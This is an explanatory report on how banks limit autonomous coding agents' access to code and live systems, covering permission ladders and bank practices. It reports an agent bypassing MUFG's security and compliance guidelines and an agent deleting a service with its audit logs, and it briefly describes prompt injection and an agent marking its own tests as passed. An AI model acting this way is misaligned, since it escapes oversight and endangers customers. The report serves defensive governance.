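# Autonomous coding agents in bank software engineering and the limits on their access to code and live systems

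## What coding agents do and how a code change reaches a bank's live systems

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text. A coding agent is a language model that carries out a programming task over many steps without a person directing each one, using tools to open files, run commands and submit work. Banks depend on software that their engineers change every day. Since 2025, some banks, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and BNY, have handed part of that work to coding agents. An agent needs access to the bank's code to do this work, and the bank has to decide how much access to give it.

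The most important limit is on access to production, the live systems that serve customers and markets, as opposed to development and test environments. Engineers can restore the previous version of a faulty program, but that does not reverse the payments it sent or the trades it placed. The bank has to ask the recipient to return the money, or trade out of the position at whatever price the market offers. It also has no reliable way to recover a copy of confidential client data that has left its control. Many customers depend on the same few systems, so one bad release can lock a large share of them out of their accounts at once. GitHub, a company that hosts code for other organisations, lists financial platforms in its *Application card* for Copilot agents among the domains that require particular care.

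### Assistants and agents

Suppose a bank's payments service uses a library, a package of ready-made code, to read the dates in payment messages. The library's maintainers publish a new version that fixes a security flaw and renames two functions that the service calls. Someone has to update the service to use the new version of the library and fix whatever breaks.

To upgrade a library with a coding assistant, a developer opens each affected file and starts to type the new function's name. The assistant suggests the rest of the line, which the developer accepts or ignores. After going through the files, the developer runs the tests. With an agent, the developer writes one instruction, to upgrade the library and fix what stops working, and comes back later to a finished proposal. GitHub lists such upgrades among the jobs it intends its agent to do.

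*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) sorts coding tools by how much work they handle at once. Line completion handles lines, the assistants that followed it handle functions and files, and agents handle whole features or tickets (written requests for a piece of work). The main risk grows with the unit of work, from a minor distraction with line completion, to invented code with the later assistants, to unintended changes to the repository or infrastructure with agents. In Goldman Sachs' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2025), Russell Kaplan, the president of Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, made a similar distinction to Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti. Kaplan said that an assistant answers in real time, while an agent works on a delegated task for tens of minutes or hours and returns code that it has already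 tested. He was describing a product to a customer, but he also repeated a less flattering comparison, that Devin is like "an army of junior engineers" who still need steering.

For setting limits, the important difference between a coding assistant and a coding agent is who performs the steps around the code. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a developer with an assistant still has to create the branch, write the commit messages (notes that describe each saved change), push the changes to the server, open the pull request and get a review. The developer does all of this through their own account, so the assistant needs no rights of its own on the server that holds the bank's code, but an agent that takes over those steps does. Some code editors blur this distinction with an "agent mode" that makes a series of edits by itself, although it makes them in the developer's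 local environment.

### What agents could do in late 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

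OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives less encouraging figures for research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but at 25% of the work of writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

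The two sets of results measure different things, and the second is probably the better guide for a bank. Much of the work on a bank's systems lacks the clear finish of a task with a checkable answer, and those systems are large and specific to the bank. Kaplan told Argenti that writing code inside an existing codebase is much harder than building from scratch, citing Goldman's proprietary frameworks and programming languages as an example.

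A library upgrade is one of the easier tasks for a coding agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests that five agents had opened in popular open-source Python projects by November 2025. Maintainers accepted 7,293 of them, or 77%. OpenAI's Codex raised that average considerably, because maintainers accepted 90% of its pull requests and about 55% of those from the other four agents combined. Narrow, well-defined tasks generally fared better than tasks that required a broad understanding of the project. Accepted changes can still be wrong, but the study found agents' changes no more prone to defects than people's, and most of the differences were not significant.

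### One change, from the task to production

The bank keeps the payments service's code and the full history of its changes in a repository. The agent begins by searching the repository for every place where the service calls the library and for instructions on how to build and test the service, so it needs permission to read the repository. By default, GitHub's agent can read only the repository that the developer names when starting the task, but the bank can configure wider access.

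The agent then creates a branch, a separate line of changes that leaves the main version untouched, and works on it in a loop. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with a small bug. The model runs a test to confirm that it fails, reads the relevant files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again until they all pass. After each step, the software around the model, called the harness, adds the result to the session record and sends the whole record back to the model. In the library example, the first run after the upgrade would fail at the two renamed functions. To save its work on the server, the agent needs permission to write to a branch but not to the main version. GitHub's agent can push only to a single branch, either a new one or the branch of an existing pull request, and cannot write directly to the main version.

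Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, which proposes a change to a repository for checks and review before anyone accepts it. Opening a pull request is a separate permission. GitHub split it from the previous one in *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), so its agent can leave a change on a branch for a developer to inspect before any pull request exists.

Opening a pull request does not change the main version, but it can start the pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release code after a developer or agent submits or merges a change. The pipeline can hold secrets, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that give a program access to another system. If the agent has changed a script that the pipeline runs, that script may have access to those secrets. GitHub therefore treats its agent like an outside contributor, and a person must approve the run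 before the pipeline starts. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes this approval step. Test results then arrive faster, and GitHub says the owners of some repositories may want that speed "despite the risks".

Someone now has to approve the change. A careful reviewer of the library upgrade would check more than the renamed functions, such as whether the new version treats time zones as the old one did, because the existing tests may never have covered that. The server can require this review if the main version is a protected branch, which the server changes only when a proposal meets set conditions. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, those conditions can include approval from a code owner, the person or team who must agree to changes in named files. Under the rules in GitHub's *Review output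 from Copilot*, the developer who asked for the upgrade cannot give the required approval, so another reviewer must. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September 2026 that administrators can let an approval from the company's AI reviewer count, though this setting is off by default.

Merging a pull request accepts the proposed change into the main version of the code and requires a further permission. A person can merge it with a click or set it to merge automatically once it meets the conditions, which usually include automated checks. GitHub accepts a skipped check as well as a successful one. Unless an administrator has tied a check to one particular app, any account that can write to the repository can set the check's result, so an agent with write access could mark its own tests as passed.

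After the merge, the pipeline builds the new version of the payments service and releases it to production. Permission to deploy, meaning to start or approve that release, is separate from permission to merge only if the bank makes it so. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes controls that let a bank name up to six people or teams as reviewers, one of whom must approve the release before it goes ahead. The bank can also bar whoever started the release from approving it, and the server withholds the production secrets until a reviewer approves. If the pipeline instead releases every merged change without requiring approval, an agent that can merge can also change what customers use. Argenti told Kaplan about a similar arrangement on a weekend project, a website for a recording studio that went live automatically with each commit.

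### The ladder of permissions

The upgrade required six permissions: read, write to a branch, open a pull request, approve, merge and deploy. A seventh, the permission to change permissions, was not used in the upgrade but controls who holds the other six. The table compares all seven with the standard roles in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*. Other hosting systems use different names and divide some of the permissions differently.

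| Permission | What it allows in the library example | Lowest GitHub role that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the service's code and its history | Read |
| Write to a branch | Save the upgraded code apart from the main version | Write |
| Open a pull request | Put the upgrade forward for review | Read, if the change sits in a separate copy of the repository |
| Approve | Give an approval that counts towards the required number | Write |
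| Merge | Make the upgrade part of the main version | Write |
| Deploy | Release the upgraded service to customers | Write, if the pipeline can release code and no other rule stops it |
| Change permissions | Alter the rules and decide who has access | Admin |

Least privilege is the rule that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them, so an agent upgrading a library should have only the first three permissions. No standard GitHub role grants only those three for work inside the repository itself. The agent needs the Write role to save its branch, but that role also lets it approve other people's pull requests, merge them, edit and run the pipeline's scripts, and replace the secrets those scripts use. A bank that assigns the role without adding other restrictions therefore gives the agent almost every permission on the ladder.

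Branch rules and release approvals separate the permissions further. GitHub also offers narrower permissions for agents that connect as an app, with "Contents" covering the code and "Workflows" covering the files that define the pipeline.

An agent with the Admin role could bypass most of these controls. Only administrators can edit the branch rules, and by default neither those rules nor the release approvals apply to administrators. The agent could merge its upgrade without an approving review and release it without the required approval. The bank can extend the rules to administrators, but the agent could then remove them.

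It also matters where a limit is set. The harness determines which tools a model can call, so a vendor can restrain its agent by withholding a merge command. But Ben Sghaier and colleagues point out that a new version of the harness can change the available tools even when the model stays the same. In the session they illustrate, an update had installed itself without any action by the user. A permission set on the bank's own server does not depend on the agent's version.

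The ladder ranks permissions by how close they bring an agent to changing live systems, which roughly matches how hard the results are to undo. An engineer can delete a branch in seconds and reverse a merge with another change, but a release may already have sent payments by the time anyone reverses it. The exception is read access, which comes first because it changes nothing. If an agent with only read access leaks confidential code or client data, no later change to the repository can undo the leak.

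## What banks have let coding agents do since 2025

Banks have described the work they give to coding agents in far more detail than the permissions the agents need to do it. Goldman Sachs, Citi, BNY, Deutsche Bank, MUFG and JPMorgan have spoken about AI coding tools or agents since 2025. In the statements that follow, only Citi rules out deployment by agents, and no bank reports letting an agent approve, merge or release a change by itself. Some of the detail comes from vendors with a product to sell or from anonymous employees, and it deserves less weight than a bank's own account of its rules.

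### Devin at Goldman Sachs and Citi

In July 2025 Goldman's Marco Argenti told CNBC that the bank was testing Devin and would soon use it alongside about 12,000 human developers. According to Axios, the tasks would include updating internal code. Argenti planned to start with hundreds of separate copies of the agent and thought the number might reach thousands. Cognition, Devin's developer, said Goldman was the first major bank to use it.

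In the remarks quoted in *Goldman Sachs doesn't have to hire a $180,000 software engineer* (Fore, 2025), the only limit Argenti described was supervision. He expected engineers to describe a problem clearly, turn it into instructions and supervise the agents' work. He did not mention which repositories Devin could read, or whether it could merge a change after an engineer had looked at it.

Argenti justified using so many agents on productivity grounds, hoping that Devin would deliver up to three or four times the gains of earlier AI tools. American Banker's *#3 Marco Argenti gives Goldman Sachs coders an AI helper*, part of a 2026 list of innovators in finance, still described the work with Devin as a pilot and reported efficiency gains of up to 20%. Without a figure for the earlier tools, an outsider cannot tell whether 20% falls short of his hopes. The article also says that developers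 now set the specifications and review the results after the agent writes the code. That could mean that the server requires a developer's approval before a merge, or only that developers are expected to review the code.

Citi also chose Devin at about the same time. American Banker's *Citi is rolling out agentic AI to its 40,000 developers* gives a library upgrade as the typical task. Devin works through the upgrade much as in the earlier payments example, then presents its findings to a person for approval. Citi also uses it to translate code between programming languages, apply vendors' patches, and write tests and documentation.

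Citi's chief technology officer, David Griffiths, advised against asking Devin to build a complicated feature from start to finish. Russell Kaplan of Cognition, which makes Devin, spoke more ambitiously of scaling it across "some of the most critical development work in the sector". Griffiths's account is better evidence of what Citi allowed, because Citi grants the access.

Griffiths also said Citi was "certainly not allowing any kind of deployment of code by the agents". The agents hand their work to a developer, who accepts it only after automated tests and human review. This suggests that a person also performs the merge, but Griffiths did not say whether the server would block an agent that tried to do so. GitHub's standard Write role allows merging unless other rules prevent it.

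Citi also lets its agents draw on the bank's internal repositories but not fetch code from the web, a rule it already applied to GitHub Copilot. The rule keeps out code of unknown origin, but it does not confine an agent to the repositories its task requires. An agent that can search the work of 40,000 developers could expose far more than one that can read only the code for a single service. A library upgrade needs the new version of the library, which usually comes from outside the bank, so Citi presumably brings approved versions into its own stores first.

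Griffiths said that Citi supplies Devin with its documentation and best practices so that the agents always act in a compliant way. Such guidance makes compliant changes more likely, but it does not prevent non-compliant ones. He made a sounder point later in the same interview, when he said that agents are technology systems that need entitlements (rules on what they may access), identity, security, quality checks and automated testing.

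Citi argued for going beyond an assistant because agents could work faster. Griffiths estimated that regular users of Copilot became 5% to 15% more productive, while an agent could complete certain tasks two to 20 times as fast. These figures are hard to compare because the Copilot estimate covers a developer's overall productivity, while the agent estimate covers only tasks that suit agents.

In April 2026 Citi introduced Arc, a platform on which its developers build agents for specific uses across the bank. Citi's *Introducing AI Agents* (2026) says the bank will monitor, audit and govern every agent. Griffiths described the platform to Axios, whose *Citi moves into agentic AI* reports that employees and managers can watch agents work and stop their tasks. Stopping a task helps only if someone notices the problem in time, so it is a weaker protection than withholding a permission. Citi's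 main example for Arc is preparing a banker for a client meeting. Neither account mentions the 2025 ban on deployment, so it is unclear whether the ban covers agents built on Arc.

### BNY's digital employees

BNY gives its agents company logins and human managers, and calls them "digital employees". It had dozens by June 2025, according to *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking* (Bousquette, 2025). There were two types: one validated payment instructions and the other cleaned up vulnerabilities in code. Chief information officer Leigh-Ann Russell said a digital engineer can log in to company systems, see a vulnerability, write a patch and pass it to a human manager for approval.

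Each type can run as a few dozen instances, and BNY assigns each instance to narrow work within one team. Russell said that this prevents any digital employee from having broad access to information across the company. On paper this limit is tighter than Citi's, but its strength depends on whether the login's permissions enforce it. A single team may also have more access than its agent needs. The team that runs a payments service, for example, could hold the code, test data and credentials for releasing new versions, and an agent that writes patches needs only some of these.

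Russell did not say whether the manager who approves the patch reads the code or relies on the test results, or who merges and releases the patch afterwards. A manager who assigns an agent's work may not be the code owner for the files it changes. If the server accepts the manager's approval alone, the person who knows the code best may never see the patch.

By October 2025, BNY had expanded the programme to more than 100 digital employees, some working on engineering and code repair, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*. Chief executive Robin Vince said each one had a login and an email account, which let it operate much as a person would inside the bank. Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* later reported more than 130, and Microsoft, which supplies BNY with cloud computing and Copilot tools, reported nearly 140 in 2026. These totals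 include agents for payments, client inquiries and other work, so they do not show how many agents write code.

The email accounts add to what an agent can reach. BNY wanted them so that digital employees could contact their managers about problems they could not solve. That requires emailing only a handful of colleagues, but an agent with an unrestricted account could also send code or client data outside the team.

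Forrester, a research firm that worked with BNY for months and presents the bank as a success, says that BNY scoped and monitored each agent. Michael Demissie, the bank's head of applied AI, told the firm that every action is auditable and that the bank logs the rationale. The record of actions is more dependable than the rationale, which the model writes and which may not match what led to the action.

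Microsoft also describes BNY's sixteen-step process for turning an idea into a working agent, which includes review boards, compliance checks and model risk evaluations. This process controls which agents the bank uses, but someone still has to check each patch that an approved agent writes. Similarly, one of BNY's digital employees corrects the country code on a cross-border payment and then submits the payment to a person for review. That agent works much closer to live transactions than one that proposes a patch, so a missed error could reach a customer sooner.

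JPMorgan was less certain about how to connect agents to its systems. In June 2025, Derek Waldron, its chief analytics officer, told Bousquette that agents differ from both employees and traditional software and may need their own type of access management. The bank had not settled how much access to give them and would have to decide case by case. It may have set firmer rules since then.

### Goldman's restriction on traders and bankers

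By 2026 people outside engineering were also using coding agents for vibe coding, the industry's term for describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI tool write it, often without reading the code. In July 2026 Argenti said that Goldman's traders, private wealth staff and other business people were building tools this way and then sending them to engineers for "hardening", the work that makes a prototype reliable and secure enough for production.

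Goldman has since narrowed access. According to *Goldman Sachs* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report of 2 November, internal guidance updated in October reserves Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and GitHub's AI coding tools for engineers. "Strats", the quantitative developers who work between trading and technology, also keep their access.

Traders and bankers had used the tools for months to monitor client trading flows, model positions and produce text and graphics. Cornelißen writes that the affected teams have no internal replacement for now. Although the restriction is dated to October, Butcher writes in *As Goldman Sachs restricts vibe coding, developers express how annoying it is* that it is thought to have begun a few months earlier. Separately, Goldman's bankers in Hong Kong lost access to Anthropic's models amid tensions between the United States and China,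 according to finews.asia's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Usage in Hong Kong*.

In giving the bank's reason, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that Goldman makes tools available so that its people can find the best uses for them. After a period of experimentation, in which it considers productivity, risk management and other factors, it gives the tools to those "best suited to leverage them for the long term". The spokesperson did not identify an incident or a particular risk, and Cornelißen calls the justification thin.

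A senior Goldman developer, speaking anonymously to Butcher, gave more specific reasons for the restriction. People had created hundreds of tools, and the number itself had become a problem. Some of the tools involved sensitive data, and salespeople and traders owned theirs individually and might pass them around a team. But the developer also described "massive pushback" against the restriction and said that people who had never coded before had built useful things.

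An unnamed developer at JPMorgan had a similar complaint about vibe coding. The developer said that colleagues outside technology build whole products, and engineers then have to explain why the bank cannot put them into production. The missing parts include authentication (checking who a user is), entitlements, end-to-end testing, and the work of building and deploying the software. Two anonymous accounts cannot show how common the problem is, but they fit Argenti's description of hardening, since every prototype that a trader hands over creates work for an engineer.

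The tiered permissions do little to control these tools, because a trader who builds a program and runs it on their own computer may never open a pull request or start a pipeline. If the program monitors live client trading and the trader acts on its output, it serves as a production system without having passed any of the usual checks. The agent that writes the program may also be able to read whatever the trader can, including client data.

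Goldman's restriction reduces both risks by limiting who may direct an agent. Outsiders cannot tell from the restriction what the agents can do when an engineer directs them. Withdrawing Claude Code from a trader does not remove the programs the trader built with it, and Goldman has not commented on whether staff may keep using those tools.

BNY took the opposite approach and encouraged staff throughout the bank to build AI tools on Eliza, an internal platform that offers models from several companies under the bank's own controls. Forrester reports that about 50,000 people work on Eliza, that more than one in three employees has built a custom agent there, and that the bank had more than 160 AI solutions in production. By November 2026 BNY was running more than 400 AI-enabled solutions through the platform, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build*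 (2026). The counts measure different things, but they suggest that few staff-built agents become shared systems.

The comparison with Goldman is imperfect, because a custom agent on BNY's Eliza platform that summarises risk reports can do much less than Claude Code running on a trader's computer. BNY's approach keeps more of the benefit that Goldman's traders say they have lost, but it depends on the platform's controls working for tens of thousands of people, whereas Goldman has a smaller and more technical group to oversee. Without failure rates from either bank, an outsider cannot tell which approach is safer.

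### A modified agent at MUFG and token allowances at Deutsche Bank

MUFG, a Japanese banking group, built its own version of Claude Code because the original was too effective at accessing information and bypassing the bank's security and compliance guidelines, according to WatersTechnology's *MUFG builds internally compliant version of Claude Code*. Stu Taylor, who heads AI for the group's global markets business outside Japan, said that all the AI tools the bank uses keep a person involved. Taylor also considers public agent harnesses difficult to manage, according to a Japanese-language version of the story, *MUFG、コンプライアンス対応の「Claude Code」を開発*. With its own harness, MUFG can decide which tools the model may call.

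MUFG's complaint is more direct evidence of a problem with an agent than Goldman's statement, because it concerns what the tool did. How serious the problem is depends on the kind of guideline the agent bypassed. If the guideline was only a written rule, the agent may have used access it already had. If it was a technical control, the control itself is weak, and a new harness would not stop other programs from getting past it.

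Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in December 2026 that MUFG's bank in Japan had set up access to Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models for other companies. The bank's developers were already using the tool, according to FinWave Japan's *MUFG、AWSと生成AI活用を加速、全従業員が使いこなす「AIネイティブ企業」へ* (2026). The bank had prepared its Bedrock environment to meet strict data privacy and security requirements.

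Bedrock lets the bank control where the model runs and where the bank's code goes when the agent sends it to the model. It does not by itself limit which files the agent can open or which commands it can run on a developer's computer. The modified version in global markets seems aimed at such risks. The two MUFG businesses may therefore have dealt with different problems, so their choices do not necessarily conflict.

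In July 2026 MUFG, its IT company, Red Hat and IBM Japan announced a partnership to apply AI-driven development across the bank's financial systems, as reported in クラウド Watch's *三菱UFJ銀行、レッドハット、日本IBMなど4社、AI駆動型開発の金融システムへの適用に向けた戦略的パートナーシップを締結* (2026). The core banking system will be a hard test because it has kept the same architecture since 1987 and its in-house programs alone contain about 150 million steps, roughly lines of code. DeveloperZine's *1億5,000万ステップの勘定系をどう変えるか？* describes a trial in which MUFG's IT company had an agent write code for this system in PL/I, an old mainframe language. The trial ran into a limit on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

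Deutsche Bank rations its engineers' use of AI by token. Roux, the chief information officer of its investment bank, told Reuters that engineers receive an allocation and can request more if they demonstrate value, according to PYMNTS's *Deutsche Bank Points to Proven Returns on AI Investments*. The allocation controls cost and gives the bank a reason to ask what an engineer is doing with the tool. It does not limit access to code, because an engineer with a small allocation can still run an agent on a sensitive repository.

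Deutsche Bank's *How AI is reshaping the software behind everyday banking* (2026) names GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist as the bank's coding assistants. More than 15,000 developers have such tools, and the bank holds them responsible for the code they commit, as PYMNTS notes in its comparison with Goldman. The word "assistant" is not enough to show how much the tools may do, because GitHub sells both an assistant and an agent under the Copilot name.

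### The stated limits against the ladder of permissions

Most of these limits are steps that people carry out, such as reviewing a change or approving a patch. Judging them also requires knowing what the server does if the agent tries to proceed without that review or approval. None of the banks' statements covers who or what is allowed to change permissions.

In the table, "not disclosed" means that none of the statements above covers the point. A bank may still have a strict rule that it keeps private, since details of its access controls could help an attacker. JPMorgan is not in the table because Waldron's 2025 statement left every permission unspecified. Other banks may also have published limits.

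| | Goldman Sachs | Citi | BNY | Deutsche Bank | MUFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may direct the agent or tool | Engineers and strats, for Claude Code and GitHub's tools | Developers, for Devin | A human manager | Developers, for coding assistants | Not disclosed |
| Read | Not disclosed | Internal code repositories only | Access confined to one team | Not disclosed | Own version of Claude Code in global markets outside Japan; exact limits not disclosed |
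| Write to a branch | Agent writes code; branch access not disclosed | Agent writes code; branch access not disclosed | Agent writes patches; branch access not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Open a pull request | Not disclosed | Agent presents changes for review; method not disclosed | Agent submits patches for approval; method not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Approve | Developers review results; formal approval not disclosed | Human review, then a developer accepts | Human manager approves patches | Not disclosed | A person is involved; at which step not disclosed |
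| Merge | Not disclosed | Developer accepts the change; server rule not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Deploy | Not disclosed | Agents may not deploy (2025) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Change permissions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

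## Choosing which repositories an agent may read and change

For each repository, a bank must decide whether an agent may read the code and whether it may propose changes. The two answers can differ, because errors in some code do little damage even though an unauthorized person could do a great deal of damage by reading it. Citi's rule that agents use only internal code does not distinguish among the bank's own repositories, and Goldman's limit concerns who may use the tools.

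### What an agent can expose by reading

When an agent reads a file, the text goes to the model, which may run on another company's servers, and stays in the session record. The agent may also quote the text in a pull request, where everyone with access to that repository can see it. An attacker can also put text in a file that the agent wrongly treats as instructions, which is called prompt injection. That text might tell the agent to send what it has read to someone outside the bank.

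The most direct danger is secrets, such as the passwords and keys that developers sometimes write into a program so that it can reach a database. Anyone who can read the code can use them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted 28.65 million new secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, and found internal repositories six times as likely as public ones to contain them. GitGuardian sells tools that find secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures, but the difference is plausible because developers expect only colleagues to see internal code. Leaked internal credentials often give access to production systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure*. An agent with only read access could therefore find a password to a live database and get in without merging or releasing any code.

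The bank has to cancel the password in the system that accepts it, because deleting it from the file does not remove it from earlier versions. Git, the system GitHub uses to store code, keeps those versions, and an ordinary copy of a repository includes them. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

Client data often gets into a repository through a test. A developer investigating a failed payment copies the real payment message, with the customer's name and account number, into a test file. The file stays in the repository after the fix, and a search for passwords will not find the client data in it.

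The valuable part of a trading strategy is the code itself. A competitor who learned when an algorithm buys could buy first and sell to the bank at a higher price.

Banks also maintain information barriers, which are rules and controls that keep one department's confidential information from reaching another. For example, bankers advising on an unannounced takeover must not let the bank's traders learn of it. A configuration file or branch name can reveal such a deal. An agent that serves both departments and can read both sets of repositories can disclose one department's information to the other while answering an ordinary question.

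### Shared repositories, search indexes and shared agents

Some companies keep the code for many programs in one large repository. Git hosts generally grant read access to a repository as a whole, so an agent that needs the code for a reporting tool in one folder can also read the trading algorithm in another. Code-owner rules do not prevent this because they apply only to changes.

GitHub offers content exclusion, a setting that tells Copilot to ignore named files. In September 2026, GitHub extended it to the Copilot app and command-line tool (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). GitHub warns that its cloud agent does not apply these exclusions and can see and change the files. It also lists agent modes in code editors as unsupported, and notes that an editor may indirectly pass on information from an excluded file, such as the definition of a function.

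If a bank keeps sensitive code, such as a trading algorithm, in the same repository as less sensitive code, it is better off copying the less sensitive code into a new repository, without the old history, and giving the agent access to that one. Moving the trading algorithm out of the shared repository would leave its earlier versions in the history, where the agent could still read them.

A search index can expose code from repositories an agent is not allowed to open, even if the bank has separated them carefully. The search service copies the text of every repository and answers queries from that copy, so the code server never checks whether the agent may open the original file. An agent with access to one repository can then retrieve passages from all of them. The bank can prevent this by having the search service check the agent's permissions before it returns each result, or by building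 separate indexes for code of different sensitivity.

Sharing an agent can also let developers read repositories that their own accounts cannot open. In Devin, an "organization" is a group of users inside a customer's account, with its own machine and repositories. According to Cognition, all members of an organization can access every repository granted to it, and administrators do not set access for each user. Cognition suggests matching each organization to an existing GitHub team, which avoids the problem if everyone on the team already has the same access. No organization should include people from both sides of an information barrier.

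### What agents gain from reading more code

The case for letting an agent read many repositories is that programs depend on each other. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a login failure involving two open-source programs. One program merged several cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in, into a single header. The fix required that program to keep the cookies as a list and the other to send each one separately. Changing either program alone would have left users unable to log in.

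*CrossSWE* contains 171 tasks that require changes in at least two repositories. The best of five models solved 58% of them, and the most common type of failure, at 44%, was inconsistency between repositories. An agent that can read only one of the repositories involved has to guess what the code in the others requires.

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared broad and narrow repository access by giving the same agent 89 tasks under each. With broad access, the agent could see and edit all the related repositories in a single run. With narrow access, it had a separate run for each repository that needed a change and could see only that repository. A task counted as solved only if every repository passed its tests.

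| | Tasks | Solved with broad access | Solved with narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 29 | 10 | 13 |
| New features | 60 | 26 | 19 |
| All | 89 | 36 | 32 |

The overall advantage of broad access is small. Twelve tasks succeeded only with broad access and eight only with narrow access, a split that could easily be due to chance. The narrow runs also made about three times as many requests to the model, because each repository had its own full run. With a fixed budget, narrow access might have done worse.

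The difference between bug fixes and features is also uncertain, but plausible. The cause of a bug is often in one place, and a smaller workspace may keep the agent focused on it. A new feature may require compatible changes to how two programs exchange information. In one task, the agent with broad access used the code in one repository to write compatible changes in the other, while the agent with narrow access made wrong assumptions about the code it could not see.

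An agent can have permission to read more repositories than it can change. In another task, the agent put part of its fix in a repository meant only for reference and failed to change one of the repositories it should have. A bank could let the agent read such a reference repository but not write to it. Neither benchmark tests broad read access combined with narrower write access. GitHub already limits its cloud agent to changing one repository per run.

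Both benchmarks use public code, so they measure the benefit of reading but not the harm that a bank would face. A gain of four tasks in 89 does not justify opening every repository. The evidence fits a narrower default, in which the agent reads the repository it is changing and the bank adds non-sensitive repositories that the task depends on. Adding these matters more for features than for bug fixes.

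If the neighbouring code is too sensitive for the agent to read, the bank can instead describe its interface, meaning the functions that other programs may call and what each one returns. However, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that files written to guide agents through a repository did not generally raise their success rate and increased costs by over 20%. Agents followed specific instructions in the files, but overviews of the code did not help. Those agents could already read the code that the files described, so a precise interface description may help more when the agent cannot read the code.

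### Grading repositories and admitting them by task

The bank first needs a list of its repositories, including archived ones and personal copies, and of any search index that holds their text. For each repository, it should record the owner, the programs that depend on the code, the kind of data in the tests, and whether a merge automatically leads to a release. It should also search each repository's full history for secrets.

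It can then grade each repository twice, as in this example of a simple scale.

| Grade | Harm if the code is wrong | Harm if the wrong person reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Staff see a wrong figure or lose a convenience | The code reveals nothing useful to an attacker or competitor |
| Medium | Customers receive wrong information or a slow service, but no money moves | The code shows how important systems work or connect |
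| High | Payments, trades, logins or security checks fail | The repository holds working secrets, client data, a trading strategy or information behind a barrier |

A repository's reading grade should be set by its most sensitive item, because an agent with read access can read the whole repository. The grade for the harm that wrong code could cause should take account of the programs that use the code. For example, a mistake in a small library that reads dates could delay payments if the payments service relies on it. The repository's owner can propose both grades, but someone who knows the bank's information barriers should check them.

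Every repository should start closed to agents. GitHub switches its cloud agent off by default for business customers, but once an administrator enables it, users can run it in every repository that nobody has opted out. To prevent this, the bank has to use GitHub's setting that enables the agent only for selected repositories. Devin has no access until an administrator grants it, according to Cognition's *Git Integrations*. The administrator can grant access to a single repository or a whole group, and a group grant opens every repository in the group, regardless of grade.

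In an article promoting the software company Coder, the trade site Platform Engineering calls locking agents down at the start the most common mistake. It recommends first observing which models and tools people use, then setting restrictions. Observation can show a bank which uses are valuable and what they cost, but it reveals that an agent should not have read a client file only after the agent has read it. The article also describes an agent at a large financial institution that was told to resolve compliance violations and deleted a non-compliant service along with its audit logs. A bank can observe agents in low-grade repositories and keep the rest closed to them.

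GitHub recommends starting with a pilot group and periodically reviewing the records of agent sessions in repositories that hold secrets, infrastructure code or pipelines. These reviews can reveal when an agent has worked outside its task, but they happen after it has read the files. The bank should therefore revoke any secrets in a repository and remove them before giving the agent access.

The bank should then grant access for each task. A request to upgrade the date library in the payments service would list the service's repository as one to change, the library's as one to read, and a date when both permissions end. If the agent later needs a third repository, that repository's owner can judge the request separately. Many small approvals take time, so the bank could approve a standard list of low-grade repositories and require individual requests only for the others.

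### The scheme of Hsu and colleagues

The bank also needs a consistent way to record what it has decided. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard profile for each agent that a financial institution uses. The lead author is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. He and two of his five co-authors are affiliated with MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops AI benchmarks. The paper is a working draft, not a rule that banks must follow. It expresses the scope of an agent as:

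S(D) = (T, O, A+, A−, C)

- **D** is the deployment: a particular version of the model with its harness, tools, credentials, environment and accountable owner.
- **S(D)** is the scope within which the bank says that this deployment works reliably.
- **T** is the autonomy tier, which describes how much the agent does without a person.
- **O** is the operational design domain, the setting in which the agent may work. For a coding agent, this includes the repositories.
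- **A+** is the set of action classes that the agent may use.
- **A−** is the set of action classes that the bank prohibits.
- **C** is the control envelope, the safeguards around the agent, such as human approval, limited credentials and logs.

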